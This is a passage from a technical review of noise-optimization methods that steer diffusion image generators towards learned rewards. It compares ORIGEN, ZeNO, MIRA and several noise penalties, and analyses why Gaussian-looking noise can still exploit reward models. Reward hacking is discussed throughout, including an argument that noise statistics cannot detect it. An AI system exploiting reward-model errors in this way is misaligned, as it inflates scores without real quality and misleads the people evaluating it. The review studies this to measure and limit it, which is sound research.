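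An optional refinement takes larger steps when the reward is low and smaller ones when it is high, with γ between about 0.1 and 0.4. Varying the step size this way would normally change the distribution the process samples from, so the update includes a correction term. Successful runs took an average of 12.8 steps to get within 22.5 degrees of the target direction with the refinement, compared with 14.2 without it.

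The main comparison used the one-step version of FLUX with 50 evaluations per image. The reward came from OrientAnything, a network that estimates an object's orientation. VQA-Score, a held-out metric, measured how well each image matched its prompt.

| Method | Within 22.5°, one object | VQA-Score, one object | Within 22.5°, several objects | VQA-Score, several objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNO | 79.6% | 0.663 | 47.8% | 0.756 |
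| ORIGEN, fixed step size | 85.4% | 0.732 | 67.9% | 0.804 |
| ORIGEN, variable step size | 87.1% | 0.735 | 69.2% | 0.807 |

On their own, the accuracy figures could reflect reward hacking, because OrientAnything also judged the final images. The higher VQA-Scores make that less likely. People also chose ORIGEN's images 58% of the time, compared with about 21% for each of two models trained to control orientation, but the study didn't include ReNO.

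In another test with three target directions, steering still lowered PickScore slightly, from 23.0 for ordinary FLUX images with the direction written in the prompt to 22.0 for ORIGEN's. ORIGEN's images were correct 82% of the time, compared with 31% for the ordinary images.

The large steps also move the sampler far from its original noise. Without a reward, 50 steps at γ = 0.3 would leave a correlation of about 0.0001 with that noise. This helps the sampler escape poor starting points, but it makes the method unsuitable for improving a particular image while keeping its composition.

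### ZeNO's gradient-free update

ORIGEN needs the gradient of the reward through the generator. ZeNO, introduced by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models*, replaces that gradient with an estimate from reward scores. It starts from an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which continually pulls a vector towards zero and adds noise in a balance that keeps Gaussian noise Gaussian. In discrete steps, the process is again a rotation.

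At each step, ZeNO makes N small rotations of the current vector,

z⁽ⁿ⁾ = √(1 − β) · z + √β · e⁽ⁿ⁾,

and scores the image from each. It then averages the random vectors, weighted by how far each score is above or below the mean score r̄:

u = (1/N) · Σ (r⁽ⁿ⁾ − r̄) · e⁽ⁿ⁾.

Directions that raised the reward get positive weights and those that lowered it get negative ones, so on average u points in a direction that increases the reward. Finally, ZeNO rotates z towards another fresh draw, adds η · u and rescales the result to length √d.

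In the underlying control theory, the weights are proportional to exp(r/λ), where λ acts as a temperature. With few samples, one high reward can dominate the weighted average. Kim and colleagues therefore use the linear weights above, which approximate the exponential ones when λ is large compared with the spread of the rewards. The linear weights also led to higher PickScores in their experiments.

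#### The toy comparison

Kim and colleagues compared ZeNO with gradient updates on a two-dimensional generator whose outputs form three clusters with different rewards. The table shows how often samples ended in each cluster and their divergence from the tilted distribution.

| Method | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution | 13.9% | 67.3% | 18.8% | – |
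| ZeNO | 14.0% | 70.0% | 16.0% | 0.0026 |
| Gradient updates | 41.2% | 38.4% | 20.4% | 0.2481 |

The gradient updates often led to a nearby cluster with a low reward, and the average reward was lower than with no optimization. This low reward is stronger evidence against the gradient updates than the divergence is, since plain gradient ascent isn't designed to match the tilted distribution.

The result may not carry over to images, because a few random perturbations explore two dimensions well but not 16,384. For a linear reward in that many dimensions, a gradient estimate from 16 perturbations has a correlation of only about 0.03 with the true gradient. The search can still work because, over many steps, the random parts of the estimates partly cancel while the parts along the true gradient add up.

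#### Why ZeNO rescales the vector

The rotation preserves the vector's usual length, but the added term η · u does not. Most of u is random, so it adds variance that the rotation doesn't account for. With the published settings of β = 0.01, η = 1.5 and N = 16, the added term is about 4.6 units long if the 16 scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. Without rescaling, the vector would then settle at a length of about 136 instead of 128.

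Kim and colleagues observed this drift. On SDXL-Turbo, PickScore reached 23.43 with rescaling and 23.01 without it, compared with 21.65 for a random walk that ignored the reward. They treat rescaling as a practical addition, and their proof that ZeNO approximates Langevin sampling doesn't cover it.

#### Results on images

Each ZeNO run used 200 steps with 16 candidates per step, or 3,200 image evaluations. The other methods in the table had the same number of generator calls, and the gradient-based ones also needed backward passes. The scores are PickScores, which every method except the random walk optimized.

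| Method | DMD2 | SDXL-Turbo | LCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 20.49 | 21.65 | 18.53 |
| Best-of-N | 22.29 | 23.08 | 20.65 |
| ORIGEN | 21.83 | 21.50 | 18.83 |
| Ψ-Sampler | 22.56 | 23.35 | 21.11 |
| ZeNO | 22.68 | 23.43 | 21.53 |

ZeNO did best on all three one-step generators, though its lead over Ψ-Sampler was small on two of them. Kim and colleagues attribute ORIGEN's poor scores to unreliable gradients. A temperature too high for PickScore would have a similar effect, because the fresh noise would overwhelm the reward. The comparison doesn't include held-out rewards, so it shows that ZeNO searches well but not that its images are better.

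ZeNO can also optimize rewards that have no gradient, such as whether an object detector finds the right number of objects. On SDXL-Turbo, it got the number of objects right 96.3% of the time, compared with 92.5% for Best-of-N, but it got their relative positions right only 68.0% of the time, compared with 90.0%. Kim and colleagues explain that its small steps make it depend heavily on the starting noise. Without a reward, 200 rotations of this size leave the noise with a correlation of 0.37 with its starting value, so a run is also too short to produce an independent sample from p*.

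ZeNO's results depend on its settings more than the theory might suggest. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.05 with η unchanged lowered the final Aesthetic Score from 6.00 to 4.59. For a smooth reward, the formulas imply a temperature of √β/(2η), or about 0.03 with the published settings. At that temperature, ZeNO's target is close to plain maximization. If PickScore is used on the scale shown in the table, a gain of one point multiplies the target density by about 10¹³.

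### Combining fixed seeds

A rotation combines two Gaussian vectors with weights cos(t) and sin(t), whose squares add up to 1. The same principle works for any number of vectors. If z₁ to z_K are independent Gaussian draws, called seeds, then

z = w₁z₁ + … + w_K z_K, with Σ wₖ² = 1,

is exactly Gaussian for any weights that don't depend on the seeds. Bodin and colleagues allow arbitrary weights and divide the sum by √(Σ wₖ²).

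They tested the formula on paths between inverted photographs. A classifier recognized 67.4% of the resulting images, compared with 64.6% for spherical interpolation and 62.1% for a search guided by the norm penalty. The formula was also simpler than the search and took milliseconds per path instead of about 30 seconds. In Samuel and colleagues' experiments, however, the norm-guided search did better than spherical interpolation.

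Reward optimization keeps the seeds fixed and changes only the weights, so it adjusts K numbers instead of d. The weights now depend on the seeds through the reward, so z is no longer guaranteed to be Gaussian. But the search can't leave the small space that the seeds span, which limits how far it can go.

The limit is easy to calculate for the linear reward. Each seed has its own reward sₖ = a · zₖ, an ordinary Gaussian number. The best weights are proportional to these rewards, which gives

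highest reward = √(s₁² + … + s_K²) ≈ √K.

With 100 seeds, the reward can rise to about 10 standard deviations, compared with 128 for a free vector on the shell. The same limit applies to any pattern chosen before drawing the seeds, so a checkerboard can account for only about 0.6% of the vector's power, whatever the reward.

Ten standard deviations is still far outside the normal range. The weights could move the mean of the entries to 0.078, while the mean stays within 0.023 of zero in 99.7% of fresh draws. They could also change the length to anywhere from about 118 to 138, because the seeds aren't exactly perpendicular or equally long. Rescaling fixes the length but not the mean. With nine seeds, the limit for any one pattern is about 3 standard deviations, which is close to the normal range but leaves the search much less room to improve the reward.

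#### Experiments with surrogate spaces

*Sample-Efficient Optimisation over the Outputs of Generative Models* (Willis, Duckworth and colleagues, 2025) uses this construction for rewards without gradients. Its method, O³, allows only non-negative weights and maps them to a box with K − 1 coordinates, which standard optimizers can search. Excluding negative weights lowers the limit for a linear reward to about √(K/2), or 7 for 100 seeds.

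In the main image test of O³, Stable Diffusion 2.1 received the prompt "A vehicle", and PickScore measured how well the images matched a more specific hidden prompt. The optimizer had 100 evaluations with 3 or 9 seeds and 1,000 with 90 seeds. O³ found better images than Best-of-N in every case. An older method with the same kind of seeds but no constraint on the weights did not, which suggests that keeping the noise at its normal scale was essential.

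CMA-ES, a widely used gradient-free optimizer, produced only black images when it was run on the full noise vector. It searched over one number between 0 and 1 for each entry of the vector, and a formula then converted each number to a Gaussian value. The formula converts 0.5 to zero, so searching near the middle of the range probably produced noise vectors that were much too short.

Besides random seeds, Willis and colleagues used seeds selected as the highest-scoring of many draws, or made by inverting images that already had some of the desired features. This improved the results, but selected seeds are no longer ordinary Gaussian draws, and inverted ones may fail tests of normality from the start.

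Combining good seeds doesn't always beat simple selection. In a test with Stable Diffusion v1.5, Willis and colleagues chose the best 4 of 500 draws as seeds and generated 100 combinations on a regular grid. For the prompt "A green colored rabbit.", the combinations had an average ImageReward of 1.73, compared with 1.65 for the best 100 of 600 ordinary draws. For the other two prompts, the ordinary draws scored higher, at 1.64 against 1.40 and 1.00 against 0.69. These averages describe the space of combinations rather than the best image in it, because a grid samples the space without optimizing.

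### Guarantees and costs

A guarantee about a distribution applies across many independent runs, so a single run can still produce a bad vector. Only ZeNO's rescaling and the fixed seeds restrict every vector, and both leave some patterns unconstrained.

| Rule | Across many runs | For each vector | Evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation without a reward | Exactly Gaussian | None | None |
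| Rotation with acceptance test | Tilted distribution, after enough steps | None | One per proposal |
| ORIGEN | Approximately tilted, for small steps and long runs | None | 50, with gradients |
| ZeNO | Approximately tilted, apart from the rescaling | Length √d | 3,200, without gradients |
| K fixed random seeds | Gaussian only if the weights ignore the seeds | Any one pattern limited to about √K standard deviations | 100 to 1,000 in O³, without gradients |

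Evaluation counts don't directly determine running time. ORIGEN's 50 evaluations took about 53 seconds on FLUX, including computing the gradients. ZeNO can process its 16 candidates in parallel. With SDXL-Turbo on one consumer graphics card, it overtook Best-of-N within 100 seconds. After 300 seconds it had a PickScore of 23.52, while Best-of-N had levelled off at 23.20.

In the published experiments, both ORIGEN and ZeNO also keep the highest-scoring result from the whole run instead of the last one. This raises the reward but adds another selection step, so even a perfect sampler would no longer return draws from the tilted distribution. Fixing the number of steps in advance and using the final vector avoids this extra selection.

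## Why Gaussian-looking noise can still exploit the reward

The checks, penalties and projections described so far depend only on the noise vector, not on the reward. Adding more noise statistics cannot fully prevent reward exploitation, because a vector can look exactly like Gaussian noise and still have the highest reward.

### A random direction

The gap is easiest to see with the linear reward a · z, where a is a unit vector drawn uniformly at random. Ordinary seeds score between −3 and 3 99.7% of the time, but the best vector on the Gaussian shell, √d · a, scores √d, which is 128 for d = 16,384. An ordinary seed scores that high about once in 10³⁵⁶⁰ draws.

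As noise, however, √d · a is ordinary. Because a is a random direction, √d · a is uniformly distributed on the sphere of radius 128, just like a Gaussian draw rescaled to that length. Any test that doesn't use a and flags 1% of rescaled draws therefore has a 1% chance of flagging √d · a, however many statistics it includes.

Smaller moves are just as hard to detect. Rotating a seed by 4.5 degrees towards the direction a raises its reward by about 10 standard deviations, but the result is still a mixture of two independent random directions, just like the result of rotating it towards fresh noise.

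A test that uses the vector a only has to compute a · z. But a · z is the reward, which the optimizer is supposed to raise, so a high value could result from either exploitation or success.

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves more generally that no method of detecting unusual inputs can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which kinds of unusual input matter. Noise penalties based on uneven spectra or correlated neighbouring values rely on such assumptions. These are reasonable because real reward gradients are highly structured, but even a small error in them can let the optimizer exploit the reward. Suppose a penalty blocks the patterns that make up 99% of the squared length of a, and the remaining 1% looks random. The optimizer can still follow that remainder to a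 reward of 128 · √0.01 = 12.8, which a fresh draw would exceed about once in 10³⁷ tries.

Comparing several runs can reveal a pattern that isn't visible in a single noise vector. If 20 runs with the same linear reward each reach a score of 10, their noise vectors share a component along a. The average of the 20 vectors then has a squared length of about 919. For fresh draws it would be 819, with a standard deviation of 9. This test would be weaker with a real reward, because the gradient points in different directions for different seeds.

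### Nonlinear rewards

Real rewards are not linear in the noise, but this doesn't make them safer. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality concerns any set of noise vectors, for example all those whose images a reward model badly overrates. If a fresh draw lands in the set with probability p, the share of draws within a distance ε of it is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below x. The formula contains neither the dimension nor anything about the generator or the reward.

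| Probability of the set | Half of all draws are within | 99% of all draws are within |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1 units | 5.4 units |
| 1 in a million | 4.8 units | 7.1 units |
| 1 in a billion | 6.0 units | 8.3 units |

These distances are small compared with the noise vector's length of 128. With a learning rate of 0.01, one Adam step moves the vector of 16,384 numbers roughly 1.3 units, so six steps in a straight line cover more than 7 units.

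Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) used this inequality in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* to study classifiers applied to generated images. They point out that the bound is exact when the boundary between classes is flat in noise space, as it is for a linear reward. Among sets of a given probability, one with a flat boundary is therefore the hardest to reach from a random draw. If no class covers more than half of the images, over 80% of noise vectors are within 2 units of one that the classifier labels differently. A reward threshold also divides images into two classes.

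Requiring the noise to be typical barely changes the distances. This requirement limits the set to overrated images whose noise passes every check. If overrated images pass about as often as others, the set's probability stays almost the same, and so does the bound.

The inequality shows only that such vectors exist, and an optimizer may not find them. It also applies to images that deserve their high scores, which helps explain why noise optimization can improve a picture with small changes. Whether the optimizer reaches one of these images or one that exploits the reward depends on the reward's errors, which can't be inferred from the noise statistics.

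Such errors appear to be common. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that image generators trained on a wide range of rewards learned to score highly with unrealistic images full of artifacts. A frozen generator may not be able to make all of these images, since training changes the generator, but the high scores show that the reward models overrate them.

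### MIRA's argument

MIRA (Zhai et al., October 2025) concludes that noise-space regularization is insufficient and that the constraint should apply to the images. The paper's proposition is that two noise vectors can be close even when the image distributions they lead to are not. Since reward models are unreliable on unusual images, Zhai and colleagues want optimization to stay close to what the generator would normally produce.

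The proof uses a sampler with one number in place of an image. Each step multiplies the current value by θ and adds Gaussian noise of variance σ²:

x_new = θ · x_old + ε.

After T steps from a starting value z, the result is Gaussian with mean θ^T · z. For two starting values z₁ and z₂, the KL divergence between the results is

θ^(2T) · (θ² − 1)/(2σ² · (θ^(2T) − 1)) · (z₁ − z₂)².

The factor in front grows without limit as θ increases, so no single bound on the distance between z₁ and z₂ limits the divergence for every sampler.

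This is correct but has little bearing on trained samplers. For any fixed θ, the divergence shrinks to zero as the starting values approach each other. After many steps the factor is close to (θ² − 1)/(2σ²). With σ = 1, starting values 0.1 apart would have a divergence of 1 only if θ were about 14, and 50 such steps would multiply the starting value by more than 10⁵⁷. Real samplers keep their numbers within a much narrower range, and Tang and colleagues cite observations that the mapping from noise to image is smooth. Zhai and colleagues, however, show examples where tiny changes to the initial noise produced noticeably different pictures, which is more relevant evidence than the proof.

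### Nearness is not typicality

The larger problem is that the proposition concerns a constraint that Direct Noise Optimization doesn't use. Zhai and colleagues describe the method as limiting the size of noise updates, but its probability penalty depends only on whether means and covariances are plausible, not on the starting vector. A fresh draw is about 181 units from the starting vector and usually leads to a completely different picture, yet it is perfectly good noise and gets about the same penalty as the starting vector. Optimization can therefore change the image a lot without failing, and may still fail when it changes the noise only a little. The random-direction example supports Zhai and colleagues' conclusion better than their proof does.

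A constraint on the noise can control the images if it applies to the distribution of noise vectors over many runs. *Noise Hypernetworks* uses the data-processing inequality, under which passing two distributions through the same generator can't increase the KL divergence between them. So if the optimized noise has a divergence of 5 from the Gaussian, the images have a divergence of at most 5 from the generator's ordinary output.

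*Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) compares constraining the noise with constraining the images. In both cases, the objective is the average reward minus α times the divergence, and its highest possible value is α · log Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/α) over ordinary draws. Moving the constraint from the noise to the images therefore gains nothing in this ideal form.

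Penalties on a single vector don't measure this divergence. With the linear reward, raising the average score to s requires a divergence of at least s²/2, which is 50 for a score of 10 and 8,192 for a score of 128. The divergence is large because the distribution across runs has shifted towards a, even though each vector looks ordinary.

### The surrogate and the algorithm

MIRA minimizes

−r(x₀) + β · D(p(x₀|z) ‖ p(x₀|z₀)),

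where z₀ is the starting noise, x₀ is the finished image, D is the KL divergence and β is a weight. This divergence is too hard to compute for images, so Zhai and colleagues replace it in three steps.

1. They use the divergence between whole sampling paths, which is never smaller than the divergence between the final images.
2. They treat each sampling step as a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σₜ², so its log-probability is −‖xₜ − μ‖²/(2σₜ²) plus a constant.
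3. They express this distance through the score, the gradient of the log-probability. Here the score is s = −(xₜ − μ)/σₜ², which turns the log-probability into −σₜ²‖s‖²/2.

Leaving out the factor of 1/2, which β can absorb, the surrogate is the expected value of

Σ σₜ² · (‖s(xₜ|z₀)‖² − ‖s(xₜ|z)‖²).

The algorithm first generates an image from z₀ and stores S₀, the sum of σₜ²‖s‖² along that path. At each optimization step, it generates an image from the current z, computes the corresponding sum S, and takes a gradient step to reduce −r + β · (S₀ − S).

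This procedure is hard to regard as a KL constraint. S₀ is a stored number, so it has no effect on the gradient. The optimizer raises r + β · S, and the starting noise only sets where the search begins. The derivation also evaluates both scores on the same path, but the algorithm takes them from different paths. Two unrelated images can have the same S, and the surrogate would then measure no drift.

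Unlike a KL divergence, the surrogate can also be negative. Zhai and colleagues attribute small negative values to the limited number of samples. But the printed loss keeps falling as S rises above S₀, so it doesn't stop the optimizer from pushing the surrogate below zero. If s is the score from the derivation, σₜ²‖s‖² is the squared length of the noise added at that step, and the penalty favours longer noise. If the program uses the network's own score estimate, S instead depends on the size of the network's noise predictions.

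A further difficulty arises when MIRA optimizes the noise at every step, as it does in the experiments. Tang and colleagues note that the noise then determines the image completely. Each "distribution" of images is therefore a single picture, and the KL divergence between two different pictures is infinite. Zhai and colleagues leave the tightness of the surrogate to future work. For now, it is best to treat the surrogate as a heuristic and judge it by its results.

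A variant, MIRA-DPO, handles rewards that have no gradients. It generates images from two noise vectors, picks the image with the higher reward as the winner, and adjusts both vectors to raise the surrogate for the winner relative to the loser. MIRA, in contrast, penalizes the surrogate. In MIRA-DPO's two published examples with a reward for small JPEG files, the blue pig and yellow rabbit remained recognizable.

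### Rewards and distance from ordinary images

The main experiments used Stable Diffusion v1.5 with 45 animal prompts, 50 optimization steps and 100 sampling steps per image. The brightness scores use a different scale from the scores given earlier.

| Method | Aesthetic Score | HPSv2 | PickScore | Brightness | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 5.367 | 0.278 | 20.39 | −0.123 | 0.087 |
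| Best of 50 draws | 6.111 | 0.321 | 21.37 | 0.105 | 0.353 |
| Direct Noise Optimization | 9.044 | 0.287 | 25.57 | 0.945 | 1.044 |
| MIRA | 5.646 | 0.285 | 21.16 | 0.805 | 0.894 |

Zhai and colleagues measured drift by comparing the optimized images with 900 ordinary ones, 20 for each prompt. They used CMMD, a distance between two sets of images based on CLIP features. The distance was 0.063 for MIRA and 0.281 for Direct Noise Optimization. These distances are better evidence than their plots of the surrogate, because MIRA directly optimizes the surrogate.

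The distances are hard to compare because the methods achieved such different rewards. On the Aesthetic Score, MIRA gained only about 8% as much as Direct Noise Optimization, and stopping Direct Noise Optimization early might have had a similar effect. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, Direct Noise Optimization passed MIRA's final Aesthetic Score within a minute. Choosing the best of 50 ordinary draws also beat MIRA on all three learned rewards in less than two minutes, while MIRA took five.

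The brightness and darkness results are more favourable to MIRA. It kept about 85% of Direct Noise Optimization's gain, far more than selection could provide, and its pictures still showed the animals. Weak optimization doesn't explain that result, so the heuristic seems useful even if it doesn't measure what it was derived to measure.

Zhai and colleagues also found that Direct Noise Optimization's Aesthetic Score rose steadily with the number of sampling steps, while MIRA's stayed almost flat. They call the rise a hallmark of reward hacking. A simpler explanation is that each extra step adds another noise vector to optimize, which gives the search more freedom.

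### Preferences of people and GPT-4o

The 80.30% preference for MIRA over Direct Noise Optimization came from one of three studies. Zhai and colleagues limited the studies to 100 volunteers and 50 images. Participants chose the picture they would rather receive for the prompt, and "neither" or "both" counted as half a vote for each method.

| Generator | Prompts | Optimized reward | Compared with | Preference for MIRA |
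|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Animals | Aesthetic Score | Direct Noise Optimization | 80.30% |
| SDXL | First 50 from HPDv2 | HPSv2 | Direct Noise Optimization | 55.75% |
| SDXL-Turbo | First 50 from HPDv2 | HPSv2 | ReNO | 63.35% |

The much smaller advantage on SDXL may not be due to the generator, because the prompts and the reward changed too. Unlike the Aesthetic Score, HPSv2 depends on the prompt, so optimizing it is less likely to make the subject disappear. With only 50 images, 55.75% is also close to an even split. If the share of votes had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across images, the standard error would be about 3.5 points.

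GPT-4o judged most of the other comparisons. Its instructions prioritized a high reward and a good fit to the prompt, followed by preferences that included natural lighting and the absence of overly vibrant colours, extreme sharpening, and completely black or white pictures. Those last three are common faults of over-optimized images, so the instructions favour a method that optimizes cautiously. The criteria are sensible, but a different list could change the percentages.

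Even so, with the Aesthetic Score as the target, GPT-4o preferred images from Direct Noise Optimization to unoptimized ones only 42.22% of the time, although the score had risen from 5.367 to 9.044. It preferred MIRA's images to unoptimized ones 60.00% of the time.

MIRA did less well against DAS, a sampler that develops several candidate images in parallel and favours those with higher rewards. With equal running time on the 45 animal prompts, GPT-4o chose MIRA in 17 of 45 comparisons (37.78%) for the Aesthetic Score. MIRA won 77.78% for darkness and 80.00% for brightness. For the Aesthetic Score, it won 53.33% to 57.78% of comparisons against two other samplers and the best of 50 draws, too close to 50% to show an advantage with so few prompts. MIRA needed 9 GB of memory, and DAS needed 24 GB.

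### Constraining the sampling path

In *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) later constrained the path from noise to image more directly. They treat the network's noise prediction at each step as a variable and adjust it to raise the reward. The gradient passes only through the sampler's arithmetic, which makes the method about ten times as fast as Direct Noise Optimization.

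After each update, the program runs the sampler again. In the first half of sampling, it mixes each adjusted prediction with a new one from the network, starting with the network's prediction alone and gradually giving the adjusted one up to half the weight. In the second half, it uses the adjusted predictions unchanged. The mixing therefore constrains the image mostly while the broad layout forms. Removing it raised the reward further but lowered the held-out scores.

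Zhang and colleagues optimized HPSv2 on 1,600 prompts from GenAIBench. The table multiplies HPSv2 and the held-out VQAScore by 100.

| Generator | Method | HPSv2 | VQAScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | No optimization | 24.74 | 61.01 | 0.047 |
| | Best of 10 draws | 28.17 | 66.85 | 0.610 |
| | Direct Noise Optimization | 30.20 | 62.55 | 0.414 |
| | Direct Trajectory Optimization | 39.20 | 67.61 | 0.617 |
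| SDXL | No optimization | 27.54 | 71.60 | 0.730 |
| | Best of 10 draws | 30.24 | 73.98 | 1.066 |
| | Direct Noise Optimization | 32.91 | 72.52 | 0.942 |
| | Direct Trajectory Optimization | 40.57 | 73.64 | 1.071 |

Direct Noise Optimization improved both held-out scores here, so its failures with the Aesthetic Score don't extend to every reward. Zhang and colleagues take their results as evidence of improvement without reward hacking. This is plausible when the baseline is unoptimized images, but compared with the best of 10 draws, their method raised HPSv2 by more than 10 points and ImageReward by less than 0.01. The only held-out score that rose clearly was PickScore, which is closely related to HPSv2 and gained about 1.6 points. Most of the extra reward may come from preferences or errors specific to HPSv2 and PickScore.

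### Flaws that an image constraint allows

Even an exact KL constraint on the images would not rule out exploiting rare errors in the reward. If the reward model overrates one ordinary image in a million, a generator that produced only those images would have a divergence of log(1,000,000), or 13.8, from its usual output. Restricting the output to the best one in a million images by true quality would give the same divergence. The divergence measures how rare the chosen images are, so a limit strict enough to block the error also blocks an equally rare improvement.

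Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyse this problem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for models trained on human feedback. If very large reward errors are common enough, a model can gain arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while its outputs are no more useful than before. If errors become rare quickly enough as their size increases, loosening the penalty makes the outputs more useful. The reward models they measured were consistent with this safer case. For image generators, however, *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* gives a proof that reward hacking, in the sense of overfitting the reward at the expense of diversity, is inevitable.

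*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared retraining runs with and without a KL penalty. The penalty slowed the rise in reward, but once the runs reached similar rewards, their images had similar faults. Adding a human-preference reward to one that only checked for the right objects delayed and reduced the hacking, but hacking could still take over in long runs. These experiments changed the generator's weights, so the amount of hacking may differ when the generator is frozen, but the reward has the same flaws in either case.

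The preference reward helped because it contained information that distance from ordinary images lacks. *GARDO* (2025) uses extra reward models to estimate which images have uncertain scores. In its experiments, applying the KL penalty to only the most uncertain 10% or so of images was enough to prevent reward hacking, and the other images could improve without the penalty. As with held-out rewards, the extra models help only if their errors differ from those of the optimized reward.

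## Choosing a constraint, its strength and a stopping point

No constraint on the noise can correct a flawed reward, so the choice between methods depends on how much reward each gains before the images get worse. A few studies compare several methods on the same generator, prompts and reward. Their rankings disagree, partly because they apply the methods at different strengths.

### Six penalties on SDXL-Turbo

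Chang and colleagues optimized the Aesthetic Score for 200 steps with the prompt "A photo of a [animal]", making four images for each of 45 animals.

| Penalty | Aesthetic Score (optimized) | ImageReward | HPSv2 | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 5.440 | 0.822 | 0.292 | 25.0 |
| No penalty | 7.975 | −0.950 | 0.209 | 19.7 |
| Pix2Pix-Zero | 7.031 | 0.071 | 0.244 | 21.0 |
| Norm | 6.626 | 0.188 | 0.250 | 21.8 |
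| KL | 6.594 | 0.272 | 0.255 | 22.2 |
| Entropy | 6.478 | 0.826 | 0.288 | 24.6 |
| Spectral | 5.863 | 0.729 | 0.277 | 25.0 |
| ReNoise | 5.806 | 0.248 | 0.257 | 23.3 |

The norm, KL and entropy penalties ended with similar Aesthetic Scores, so their held-out rewards are comparable. The entropy penalty kept ImageReward at its starting level, while the other two gained an extra 0.1 to 0.15 points of Aesthetic Score but lost most of their initial ImageReward. The spectral penalty also preserved image quality fairly well, but it raised the Aesthetic Score by only 0.42 points, compared with 1.04 for the entropy penalty.

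The other test minimized brightness for white animals, a reward that conflicts with the prompt. It used 12 animals and two generators.

| Penalty | SDXL-Turbo: brightness | SDXL-Turbo: ImageReward | SD-Turbo: brightness | SD-Turbo: ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.504 | 1.179 | 0.499 | 1.080 |
| No penalty | 0.021 | −2.275 | 0.155 | −1.519 |
| KL | 0.005 | −2.232 | 0.192 | −0.444 |
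| Norm | 0.008 | −2.119 | 0.186 | −0.377 |
| Pix2Pix-Zero | 0.070 | −1.579 | 0.371 | −0.168 |
| ReNoise | 0.108 | −0.103 | 0.401 | 0.803 |
| Spectral | 0.228 | 0.925 | 0.444 | 0.966 |
| Entropy | 0.270 | 1.038 | 0.481 | 1.131 |

The penalties that protected the images better also left them brighter. With the entropy penalty, brightness still fell by almost half on SDXL-Turbo. On SD-Turbo it fell by only 0.018, so the penalty's high ImageReward there mostly reflects how little the images changed. The SDXL-Turbo results don't settle whether the entropy penalty is better than the spectral one either, because a longer run with the entropy penalty might have reached a brightness of 0.228 with an ImageReward above or below 0.925.

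Some of the penalties were too strong for the task. When Chang and colleagues shortened the prompt to "A/An [animal]", optimization with the spectral penalty lowered the Aesthetic Score it was supposed to raise, from 5.99 to 5.74 on SDXL-Turbo and from 6.12 to 5.87 on SD-Turbo. With the entropy penalty on SD-Turbo, the Aesthetic Score rose by less than 0.1 while ImageReward fell from 0.35 to −0.33. On SD-Turbo, the unoptimized images were better than those optimized with either penalty.

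The way Chang and colleagues weighted the penalties may explain the spectral penalty's small gains. They measured the average size of each penalty's gradient on 140 images, then scaled the penalties to make these averages equal. The factors were 1 for the norm penalty, 125 for the spectral penalty, 460 for the entropy penalty and 4,700 for KL. This method is sensible, but reward optimization starts from Gaussian noise, where the scaled gradients are no longer equal. The norm penalty's gradient is almost zero there, while the spectral penalty's gradient barely shrinks as the noise improves because the penalty uses absolute values.

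With the published factors and the common weight of 0.1, the norm penalty has a gradient of 0.2 when the noise vector's length is off by one unit. The spectral penalty's formula gives a gradient of about 2 even for freshly drawn Gaussian noise. The test clipped gradients at 0.5, so if that limit applied to the length of the total gradient, the spectral penalty could have accounted for most of every step.

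### Five penalties on FLUX

Hwang and colleagues rescaled each penalty's gradient to the size of the reward's gradient, gave it a weight of 2, and optimized for 500 steps. The spectral penalty ended with the highest Aesthetic Score, 8.44, compared with 8.05 to 8.15 for the others. It also had the best held-out rewards.

These final scores mix two questions: how fast a method raises the reward, and what each level of reward costs in image quality. Comparing methods at the same reward separates the questions. If one checkpoint has reward r₁ and held-out reward h₁, and the next has r₂ and h₂, a straight line between them gives the held-out reward at an intermediate reward R:

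h(R) = h₁ + (h₂ − h₁) · (R − r₁)/(r₂ − r₁).

The published results include a checkpoint every 100 steps. With the spectral penalty, the Aesthetic Score rose from 7.656 at step 300 to 8.106 at step 400, and ImageReward rose from 0.784 to 0.824. Linear interpolation between these checkpoints gives an ImageReward of 0.815 at an Aesthetic Score of 8.0. The table lists values calculated this way for every penalty.

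| Penalty | ImageReward at Aesthetic Score 8.0 | HPSv2 at Aesthetic Score 8.0 | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.348 | 0.264 | 462 |
| KL | 0.450 | 0.274 | 453 |
| Probability | 0.640 | 0.283 | 479 |
| Norm | 0.762 | 0.290 | 448 |
| Kurtosis | 0.792 | 0.292 | 483 |
| Spectral | 0.815 | 0.293 | 376 |

For comparison, unoptimized images had an ImageReward of 0.830 and an HPSv2 of 0.296. The spectral penalty still did best, but its lead over the kurtosis and norm penalties is small. During the norm penalty's run, ImageReward moved between 0.749 and 0.833 from one checkpoint to another, so a difference of 0.05 could easily be chance. The spectral penalty's speed advantage is clearer, since it needed about a sixth fewer steps than the norm penalty.

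With PickScore as the target, the spectral penalty reached 25.14 after 400 steps and the probability penalty reached the same score after 500, so these two checkpoints can be compared without interpolation. The probability penalty had the higher ImageReward (0.606 vs. 0.563), and the spectral penalty had the higher HPSv2 (0.300 vs. 0.294). ImageReward deserves more weight here because HPSv2 shares a backbone with PickScore.

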